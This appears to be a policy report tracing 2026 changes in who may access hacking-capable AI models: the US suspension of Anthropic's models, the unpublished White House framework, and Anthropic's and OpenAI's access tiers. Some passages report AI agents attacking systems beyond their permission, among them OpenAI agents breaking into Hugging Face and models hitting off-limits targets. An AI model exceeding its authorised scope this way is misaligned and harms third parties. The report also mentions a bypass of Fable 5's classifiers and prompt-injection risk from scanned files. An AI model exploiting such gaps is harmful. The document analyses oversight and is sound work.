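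Before the release on 9 June, an attacker had to become a partner or break in to reach a model of this class. Afterwards, anyone with an account could reach the underlying model by defeating the classifiers, so protection depended on classifiers and monitoring instead of on selecting users. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models. Anthropic argued that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry.

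### The share listing and the launch dates

On 1 June, a day before the Glasswing expansion and eight days before the release of Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork for a share listing. Fiegerman (2026) reports in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* that the company had just raised 65 billion dollars at a valuation of 965 billion and might reach the stock market before OpenAI. A company preparing to list its shares has an interest in showing investors a popular new product.

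The dates alone prove little. Anthropic had tried to expand Glasswing in April, so the idea can't have come from the filing. It had also said from the start that its goal was to release such models generally. Share listings and new models both take months to prepare, and Anthropic was releasing models so often that some launch was likely to fall near the filing.

Anthropic's explanation is better evidence of hurry. It wrote that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously in order to release the model "both safely and quickly". On biology, it said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as possible, even if the safeguards were too broad. It was also unsure whether it had enough computing capacity. Subscribers would have Fable 5 at no extra cost for two weeks, then pay for their use until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore free access for them. None of this shows whether Anthropic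 was hurrying because of investors, OpenAI, or its stated aim of bringing advanced AI to as many people as possible.

Anthropic had much to gain commercially from a general release. Mythos Preview had about 200 eligible organisations after the June expansion, whereas Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to any customer it served, at twice the price of its Opus models, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes. But Anthropic also accepted commercial disadvantages by refusing or downgrading legitimate work and by requiring business customers to let it keep their data, which it later said had hurt its relations with them. Commercial pressure therefore explains the speed of the release better than it explains the design of the safeguards.

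OpenAI's timing is similarly ambiguous. It announced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Mythos Preview, and Willison called the model OpenAI's answer to Mythos. But OpenAI had started its access programme two months before Glasswing, and said it was expanding the programme because it expected to release more capable models soon. Competition may have affected the date of the April announcement, but OpenAI had already decided to let people apply for access.

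## June to September 2026: the US government begins to decide who gets access

When the White House objected in April to expanding Project Glasswing, it had no published procedure for deciding who should receive a new AI model. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for one. Before officials had finished writing the procedure, the government used a much stronger power to take two Anthropic models off the market.

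### The executive order of 2 June

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

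The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select those trusted partners, the organisations that receive the model before general release.

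The 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but there are no eligibility criteria for partners. Under a separate section, officials are to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate.

Section 3 of the order doesn't authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company that officials leave off a list of partners can't use it to challenge the decision.

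Industry had influenced these terms before anyone used them. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump shelved an earlier version, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* notes.

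### Anthropic's models go offline

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* as the first known US use of export controls of its kind.

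Nationality had suddenly become an eligibility criterion. Anthropic could not reliably check it in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers.

The government's letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials also feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern could misuse such models, according to the Reuters report in Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) also reports a concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely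 linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

These concerns need different remedies. A better safety classifier can close a gap in Fable 5's protections, but it would not protect against an unsuitable Mythos customer, because Glasswing partners used Mythos with its cyber safeguards lifted.

Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

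Anthropic's own tests found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. If those results are right, the availability argument was sound for this technique, because a foreign user could get the same help from other models, including a Chinese one. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government has not published the evidence it acted on, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something more serious.

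### How access came back

More than a hundred cyber and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government in a letter to lift the ban. They argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, which quotes the letter.

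On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions. Semafor reports that he listed them in an annex to his letter and cited "significant progress" in talks with the company. Their foreign employees could use the model too. Anthropic described the recipients as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while a source told Reuters that they included many Fortune 500 companies and many members of Project Glasswing. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objected that "no one knows how these companies are picked".

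The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

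The reversal for Fable 5 came with a better safeguard, a new Anthropic classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier better explains when Fable 5 returned than why it had to go offline.

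The main visible change for Mythos 5 was the list of recipients. Before the shutdown, about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had been eligible for Mythos through Glasswing. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access beyond the approved American group, even though the export controls had ended. Without the selection criteria, outsiders cannot judge whether the shorter list was safer.

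### GPT-5.6 and the July report

OpenAI released its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, on the same day as Lutnick's first letter, but only to a small group of trusted partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that the government had asked for the limit and that it had told officials which partners were taking part. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, described a stronger role for the government, with officials approving access customer by customer.

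The restriction applied to the whole series, including Terra, a mid-range model that OpenAI called competitive with GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy. But OpenAI also reported strong hacking improvements across all three new models, so Terra may have posed a greater risk than its general performance suggested.

OpenAI didn't want this process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners. It agreed to the limit because it saw this as the fastest way to a wide release. Although the arrangement was voluntary, OpenAI may have felt that it had little choice, especially since the government had taken a competitor's models off the market two weeks earlier.

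| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Export-control directive | Request |
| Selected customers get access | 26 June (Mythos 5 only) | 26 June |
| Who chose them | The commerce secretary approved a named list | OpenAI shared the participants with officials, who reportedly approved each one |
| General release | 1 July (Fable 5), after 19 days offline | 9 July, 13 days after the preview began |

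On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which companies could receive new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, describes a programme called Gold Eagle, under which developers would need government approval before adding partners to a launch. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) reports that the requirement covered the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

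A White House official denied this, saying that the administration did not approve private companies' releases and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when Anthropic needed the commerce secretary's permission to supply each organisation on his list. The denial may still be accurate about the voluntary framework, which didn't yet exist.

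CNBC's account relied on unnamed sources. Quartz calls Gold Eagle a clearinghouse programme, and the June order created a clearinghouse, but only to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. If Gold Eagle is that clearinghouse, officials had given it a much larger job than the order described. The evidence that the government selected customers in June is strong, but the evidence for a permanent approval system is weaker.

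### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group of companies that included those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some smaller companies attended, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says officials largely excluded smaller and open-source developers from the preview.

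The public has learned about the framework's contents through leaks. It reportedly covers closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that even the developer's employees would have limited access.

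Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models are exempt. This spares their developers a review, but Nolan reports that some of these developers fear customers would prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exemption also leaves the Chinese open models that most worry Washington unreviewed.

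Companies that wanted to become trusted partners had little guidance. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which organisations would qualify, or whether foreign governments could. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported widespread confusion about the programme and described membership as among the "hottest tickets in corporate America". Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had noted earlier that developers might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms.

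In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and the White House does not appear to have published or revised it by early December.

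### What changes when officials choose the customers

Government officials earn nothing from a sale, so they lack the seller's incentive to approve a customer whose expected damage exceeds the revenue. They may be tempted to refuse too many customers, because the public will blame the government if an approved customer carries out an attack, but may never hear about the hospital that a refused security firm would have protected.

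Developers still have some influence because they help select the partners. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), advised that early engagement with the government could let developers shape trusted-partner networks. A developer can propose its best customers as partners and leave officials to decide whether to object. The officials' review is some check on the sales incentive, but a weak one if they have no independent list of the organisations that most need help.

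Lobbying also continues once a government decides who gets access. American computer makers spent the 1990s persuading officials to raise export limits, and AI companies had already helped cut a proposed 90-day review to 30 days. The executives' letter in June may also have helped end the ban on Anthropic's models, though the new classifier and the daily talks with the company are at least as likely to have mattered. Large companies can afford lobbying more easily than a rural hospital can.

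The evidence of favouritism is thinner. Nobody has shown that a company got onto the June list through political connections, and the overlap with Glasswing may just mean that officials started from Anthropic's own selection. But the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government gave Anthropic an order but made only a request of OpenAI. Prior cooperation doesn't explain the difference, since Anthropic says the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The Amazon report might explain it, because officials had a specific bypass to worry about and Fable 5 was already on sale. If the government published its reasons, it would be easier to tell whether it was responding to the bypass or retaliating.

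There is a serious case for some secrecy. A developer that knew the NSA's exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold, much as Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall below an export limit. Publishing the test might also reveal which attacks the agency considers most dangerous, or how it carries out its own. Hackers would know whose accounts to steal if the list of trusted partners were public.

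These arguments justify hiding the test questions and perhaps some names, but not what kinds of organisation may apply, how many organisations officials have approved, or how a refused applicant can appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic publish eligibility criteria while keeping their classifiers' settings private. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and officials have not publicly explained why the framework needs protection. One official told Axios only that unclassified information is not something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. The secrecy also does little to stop developers from designing around the rules, because the leading developers have already attended the briefing.

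Outside evidence also became scarcer. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to review models in public. Anthropic later made government review part of its highest access tier.

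The reported definition could also loosen without anyone changing it. If the framework covers only state-of-the-art models, a model that needs review in August may no longer need it once a better one appears, even though the older model can still find and exploit the same flaws. The NSA could also raise its classified threshold. The June order does not require it to justify the change to Congress or wait before making it, whereas a President had to do both to raise the notification level under the computer-export rules of the late 1990s.

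## August to December 2026: access tiers widen at Anthropic and OpenAI

While the White House kept its framework private, Anthropic and OpenAI continued to publish their eligibility criteria for hacking-related work, and both rewrote them between August and early December. Anthropic's changes are easier to follow because copies of its help page for the Cyber Verification Program, the application scheme for security professionals, survive from 17 July, 24 October and 2 December.

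### Anthropic's criteria in July and December

The table sets what Anthropic asked of applicants in July beside what Anthropic asked in December.

| | 17 July 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus and Sonnet | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| Who may apply | Users with a legitimate defensive purpose | Organisations for all three tiers; individuals for the first |
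| Plans | No list of eligible plans | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team for the first tier; Enterprise and API for all |
| Evidence | None listed beyond the application | Photo ID or business registration; proof of testing work for the second tier; authority to test critical systems for the third |
| Account security | No conditions listed | A second login factor and weekly replacement of access keys; more in the higher tiers |
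| Data retention | Required | Required, unless the organisation has an exemption for Fable or Mythos models |
| Target for a decision | Two business days | Two days, two weeks or no target, depending on the tier |
| Prohibited uses | Examples: mass theft of data, writing ransomware | Examples: mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference |

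In July, approved users got relaxed safeguards on Opus and Sonnet only, and Mythos was limited to Glasswing partners. By December, individuals on the Pro plan could also apply to use Mythos, paying with usage credits on top of their subscription. Pro subscribers may already have been able to apply for relaxed safeguards on Opus and Sonnet in July, since the page at that time didn't list eligible plans.

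Individuals also lost some access. In an email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told one customer that it would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming (playing the attacker in an authorised exercise) or bug bounty work by default. Since October, penetration testing and red teaming have belonged to the second tier, which admits only organisations. A new individual member therefore gets a more capable model but can use it for a narrower range of work.

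The two lists of prohibited uses are harder to compare. Mass data theft and ransomware are missing from the December list, but this is no evidence that Anthropic now allows them. Anthropic introduced both lists as examples, and its general usage policy still applies in full. The prohibition on extortion also covers most ransomware.

Anthropic did loosen its data-retention rule. In July, customers whose data it did not keep had to set up a separate workspace where their data was kept. By late October, Anthropic let organisations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos use the programme without retention. It described this as a stopgap until eligible customers can store the data in cloud systems they control. In the meantime, it has given up part of its monitoring of these members. By December, it had narrowed the exemption to cover only work on a member's own systems.

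### Who qualifies for each tier

The first tier, Defense Access, covers jobs such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that reported flaws are real. Applicants verify their identity, describe their work and accept the terms. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in attempts and exploit writing. It is for security-testing firms and in-house teams whose core work is offensive. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as those that run power grids or transfers between banks. It allows at most 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

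Anthropic's evidence requirements for Red Team Access are specific enough that an outsider could notice if the company later loosened them. According to Anthropic, a testing firm can qualify with any one of several proofs, including a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent test report or similar work sample. Firms that meet these requirements aren't guaranteed approval.

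The CVE criterion is likely to weaken even if nobody changes it. Earning credit for finding a flaw once took considerable skill, but a firm can now do it by running an AI model over neglected software. Anthropic could still assess the firm using its registration details and its description of its work.

When Anthropic announced its three access tiers on 6 October, it moved the existing members of Project Glasswing, a large group, into the top tier, Specialized Access. They didn't have to apply, or be reapproved for current models. Anthropic had picked them mainly because many people depend on their software, whereas the new tier requires authority to test critical systems and a need that Red Team Access cannot meet. Anthropic warns that operating critical infrastructure is not enough by itself to qualify. Some Glasswing members would surely pass, but a browser maker that looks for flaws in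 its own code might not. The exception is understandable, since taking access away from a hospital or power company in the middle of its repairs would also cause problems, but it means the published criteria don't describe many of the tier's first members.

Anthropic's clearest tightening was in account security. From 15 December, Defense Access will require logins that a fake website can't capture, and it will stop accepting the long-lived keys that software uses like passwords to connect. Members had at least seven weeks' notice. Anthropic also enforces the key rule in software, keeping a customer's workspace inactive until the customer complies, so it doesn't have to take the customer's word. The page is less clear about the higher tiers. Its list of conditions includes replacing keys every seven days, while its setup instructions require customers to turn keys off. Even so, these conditions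 are much firmer than those Helton met in April, when he found the verification weak.

### Findings without prompts

Anthropic had opened another route to Mythos on 21 August, when customers with an Enterprise plan could start using Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a scanning product, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 scans a code repository the user selects and lists the flaws it finds, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested repair, which a person must approve. Users do not prompt Mythos directly, and any further work on a repair goes through the customer's existing models. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

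Customers could use Claude Security without joining the Cyber Verification Program, but they needed an Enterprise plan, a commercial condition that shows little about what a customer intends. Anthropic defends this by arguing that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer the model directly, and that someone who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less harm.

Judging by Epoch AI's review, Claude Security withholds exploit writing, the ability that set Mythos apart, and sells flaw finding, which other models came closer to matching. Anthropic also lets anyone use its public models to look for flaws in their own source code, so Claude Security offers a better way to do something that was already permitted.

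The argument is weaker for code the customer doesn't own. Anthropic describes Claude Security as scanning customers' own code, but the announcement mentions no ownership check, and anyone can copy an open-source program. A customer who scanned a popular one could get a list of unpatched flaws, then write the exploits by hand or with a less restricted model. The customer also controls the text that Mythos reads, and a file can contain instructions meant to divert the model from its task. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep Mythos within its intended scope, but gives no test results.

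Restricting the output is therefore a reasonable substitute for vetting people for exploits, but only a partial one for finding flaws. Checking that the customer maintains the code would cover much of the rest.

Anthropic later applied stricter rules to products that other companies build. In October it accepted applications only for services in which the approved firm's own staff run the model. By December it was also considering products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each product, a named company officer who takes responsibility, and data retention without exemptions.

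### Edits that no notice explains

The October page listed five reasons Anthropic might refuse an organisation. One was that the organisation mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because of a higher risk that they would pass on or repurpose the capability. Another was the risk that a government could compel access. By 2 December the whole list was gone from the page, which was still labelled "Updated October 6, 2026".

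Anthropic may have just shortened a long page. All five reasons disappeared together, including some that it plainly still applies, such as being unable to verify an applicant's identity. That makes a deliberate relaxation for military suppliers less likely. But OpenAI's removal of the words "military and warfare" in 2024 also looked like tidying, and it turned out to matter. On the December page, Anthropic invites government red teams to apply for the second tier, which fits either explanation because a government team is different from a government contractor. A surveillance company that Anthropic refused in October can't tell from the page whether to reapply.

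Anthropic also left smaller edits unexplained. Its target for deciding applications rose from two business days in July to seven in October, and in December it was two days for the first tier. The July page linked to an appeal form for customers who thought Anthropic had wrongly refused them, while according to the December page they may reapply after seven days.

OpenAI's pages contain a similar discrepancy. In August, OpenAI described both tiers of its programme as open to approved individuals and organisations. By 30 November, it had reserved the higher tier for organisations, with some exceptions for individuals. Either OpenAI tightened the rule or the August description was loosely worded. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra opens with a dated list of corrections, but its eligibility page has no such list.

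### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI launched those two tiers on 10 August, after renaming its access programme Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

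OpenAI measured the difference between tiers with its own set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for Blue customers, so Blue approval makes almost no difference for this kind of work. The previous Red model completed 57.3 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. Changing only the model behind a tier can therefore greatly increase what the tier permits, and no eligibility criterion records that increase.

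Customers had asked for the change. OpenAI said it was responding to researchers who kept running into refusals, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had the same trouble with other companies' models. Axios also noted that the timing was awkward, because OpenAI had delayed Astra over its hacking ability just days earlier. OpenAI mainly argued that defenders had little time to prepare before attackers began using AI at great speed and scale.

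OpenAI had said that access would broaden as verification and monitoring improved, but it widened access before the monitoring was ready. It promised better monitoring within weeks and a full safety report on GPT-5.6-Cyber later. Before the launch, it had rated the model's hacking ability as High, one level below Critical.

From 1 September, individual members also had to log in with a physical security key. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports that those who did not would fall back to ordinary access, and that OpenAI was tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries. After an OpenAI error disrupted some individuals' access, the company asked them to reapply under its current requirements and did not guarantee that they would get back in. Anthropic's Glasswing members had a much easier transition.

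### Access to models rated Critical

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, was its first model to reach the Critical level. Under OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In one test, Astra broke out of a web browser's protections after 29 hours, though experts found that the version it attacked lacked some of the usual defences. Astra then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

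OpenAI nevertheless sold Astra to the public but withheld some of its capabilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model would review code for weaknesses but not write exploits, and that Daybreak members would get access to more capabilities later. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can apply stricter limits to users its systems flag as high risk, which in effect creates an access tier below the standard one.

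By the end of November OpenAI had set out which approval relaxed the safeguards on each model.

| Models | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, except in some workspaces already approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
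| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI required a higher tier as its general models became more capable, and for GPT-6.2 it also closed the exception that had let some Blue users receive relaxed safeguards. This guards against old approvals automatically covering stronger models. Anthropic's approvals, by contrast, cover new models in each tier as they come out, and Mythos 5.2 joined all three tiers between October and December.

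OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, on 5 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that it went first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires a company to pass a business identity check, OpenAI's own review for Red, and a separate approval for the model. The company's staff must use a central company login, and its software can normally reach the model only from pre-approved network addresses.

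OpenAI's published criteria for these decisions are too vague for anyone to tell from them whether the company has become more or less demanding. They include identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last favours companies whose products protect many others.

The main safety evidence for GPT-6 Cyber concerns the model's own behaviour. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July, OpenAI built a test that surrounds a hard task with easy targets the model has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 5.51 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 per cent. With safety instructions in place, GPT-6 Cyber attacked none. This improvement protects against a model that exceeds its orders, but not against a dishonest customer who falsely claims permission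 to attack a target, because the model can then harm the victim while staying within the stated scope.

OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to every Red customer within weeks, create a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure, and give more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra through Blue. On 30 November, GPT-6 Cyber still needed its own approval, and most Blue customers still had standard safeguards on Astra. When OpenAI drops the separate approval, customers it has reviewed only for a weaker model will be able to use GPT-6 Cyber. A count of violations by the first customers approved for GPT-6 Cyber would help show whether that is safe.

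Riley notes that Google also gave vetted defenders access first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September. Google does not appear to have published its criteria for choosing them, so there is no published rule to compare later changes with.

### Widening, tightening and unexplained changes

| Change | Notice | Reason given | Evidence offered | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos findings through Claude Security | Dated post | Reach more defenders at lower risk | An argument, without misuse tests | Announced widening |
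| Anthropic: three tiers, with Mythos included | Plans in June and August; dated notice in October | Fit access to each team's work | New checks, without results | Announced widening with stricter checks |
| Anthropic: retention exemption | Help page | Stopgap until customers can store the data | None | Loosening of a safeguard |
| Anthropic: login and key rules from 15 December | Help page, weeks ahead | None stated there | Enforcement in software for keys | Announced tightening |
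| Anthropic: reasons for refusal removed | None | None | None | Unexplained |
| OpenAI: Blue and Red tiers | Dated post | Attackers are catching up | Capability and completion tests | Announced widening, ahead of some safeguards |
| OpenAI: security keys for individuals | Dated post, three weeks ahead | Safer use of cyber models | None needed for a stricter login | Announced tightening |
| OpenAI: Red reserved for organisations | Help page | None | None | Unexplained, perhaps a tightening |
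| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers | Dated post | Help defenders find and fix flaws | Large fall in out-of-scope attacks | Announced widening with better safeguards |

Commercial pressure probably affected the pace. Anthropic's August announcement came 11 days after OpenAI's, and its three tiers came a week after Google's launch. Anthropic and OpenAI also earn money from approved members' use. But on 2 June, well before any of those launches, Anthropic had said it intended to bring Mythos-class abilities to many more organisations through the verification programme. OpenAI is also giving some usage away. Its *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits, a hundred times what the company set aside in April. Free credits can win customers who pay later, so the offer doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

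The retention exemption comes closest to erosion, because Anthropic gave up some monitoring without announcing a replacement that was ready to use. Anthropic may have granted the exemption only to a few companies with excellent controls of their own, in which case the added risk would be small.

Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it approved and refused in each tier during these months, how many members it removed, or how much misuse it found among them. Approval rates would show whether reviewers became more lenient as applications increased. The number of removals is hard to interpret without misuse figures. It would also help to know how many former Glasswing members would qualify for Anthropic's Specialized Access if they had to apply today.

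## Which mechanisms keep thresholds from loosening unannounced

In late 2026, Anthropic removed its reasons for refusing organisations from a help page, and outsiders know this only because copies of the older version survive. Saved copies show when text has been rewritten, but a restriction can also loosen through weaker checks, outdated numbers, exceptions, access through another company's product, or a new definition of restricted work. At least ten mechanisms could detect some of these changes, but none reliably detects all of them.

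| Mechanism | What it can reveal or stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dated change logs and archived copies | Rewritten criteria and definitions, including rules for partner products | Weaker checks, exceptions, outdated numbers |
| Duty to publish and justify changes | Rewritten criteria and definitions; weaker checks, if the duty names them | Outdated numbers, undisclosed exceptions |
| Notice followed by a waiting period | Planned changes, before they take effect | Outdated numbers; reviewers who gradually become less careful |
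| Approver outside the sales organisation | Exceptions, new partner products, planned changes to criteria or definitions | Outdated numbers; reviewers who gradually become less careful |
| Auditors the company doesn't choose or pay | Weaker checks, exceptions, misapplied definitions | Openly loosened criteria, unless auditors keep the old ones |
| Test applications | Weaker checks, including a partner's | Exceptions, outdated numbers, most changes to definitions |
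| Published counts | Growth under a fixed cap, exceptions, unusual approval rates | Rewritten criteria; the reason for a change in the counts |
| Expiry and re-approval | Outdated numbers, old exceptions, approvals that carry over to stronger models | Weak checks at renewal |
| Legal liability | Any kind of loosening that leads to provable harm | Loosening that nobody can connect to a harm |
| Protection for employees who report changes | Weaker checks, exceptions, private changes to definitions | Outdated numbers that nobody inside has noticed |

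### Change logs, archives and outside trackers

A good change log gives the date, the edit and the reason. OpenAI keeps one for its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, with six entries between 9 and 29 September 2026. On 22 September, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the earlier run. The log doesn't repeat the old scores, so readers need an archived copy to compare them. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of these reports, also lists addenda for later versions of several models. OpenAI could keep the same kind of log for its eligibility pages with almost no extra work.

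A company's change log can omit changes. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the company's April 2025 safety framework, warns against relying on the framework's list of changes because it is incomplete. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further for a particular purpose. Adler was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the document, but Fortune quotes his complaint that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

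Independent archives can record policy changes that a company doesn't list. ConductAtlas' *Recent policy changes* (2026), a commercial tracker, reported 345 changes across 352 platforms by August and stated that most platforms don't announce such edits. ConductAtlas sells alerts, so it benefits from that claim, and it gives no figure for "most". Its records are still useful evidence because it stores each version of a page with the time and a hash, a code calculated from the content that would no longer match if someone altered the copy.

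Automatic tracking also flags many trivial edits. Between 2 and 5 September 2026, ConductAtlas detected a change to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, but OpenAI had only replaced some links. A person still has to distinguish edits like that from the removal of an eligibility criterion.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has people follow changes to AI companies' safety policies and look for violations, through a tracker called Watchtower. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a case that an archive alone would have missed, because Google's policy text had not changed. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. The group became suspicious because of the score. Google told the group that its safety evaluations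 of the older model still applied, and later that it had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to the Midas Project that the updated Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

The cases Gallagher describes all concern safety frameworks and model releases. Eligibility pages need the same attention, because a company can change who gets a capability without revising its framework.

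### What the disclosure laws require

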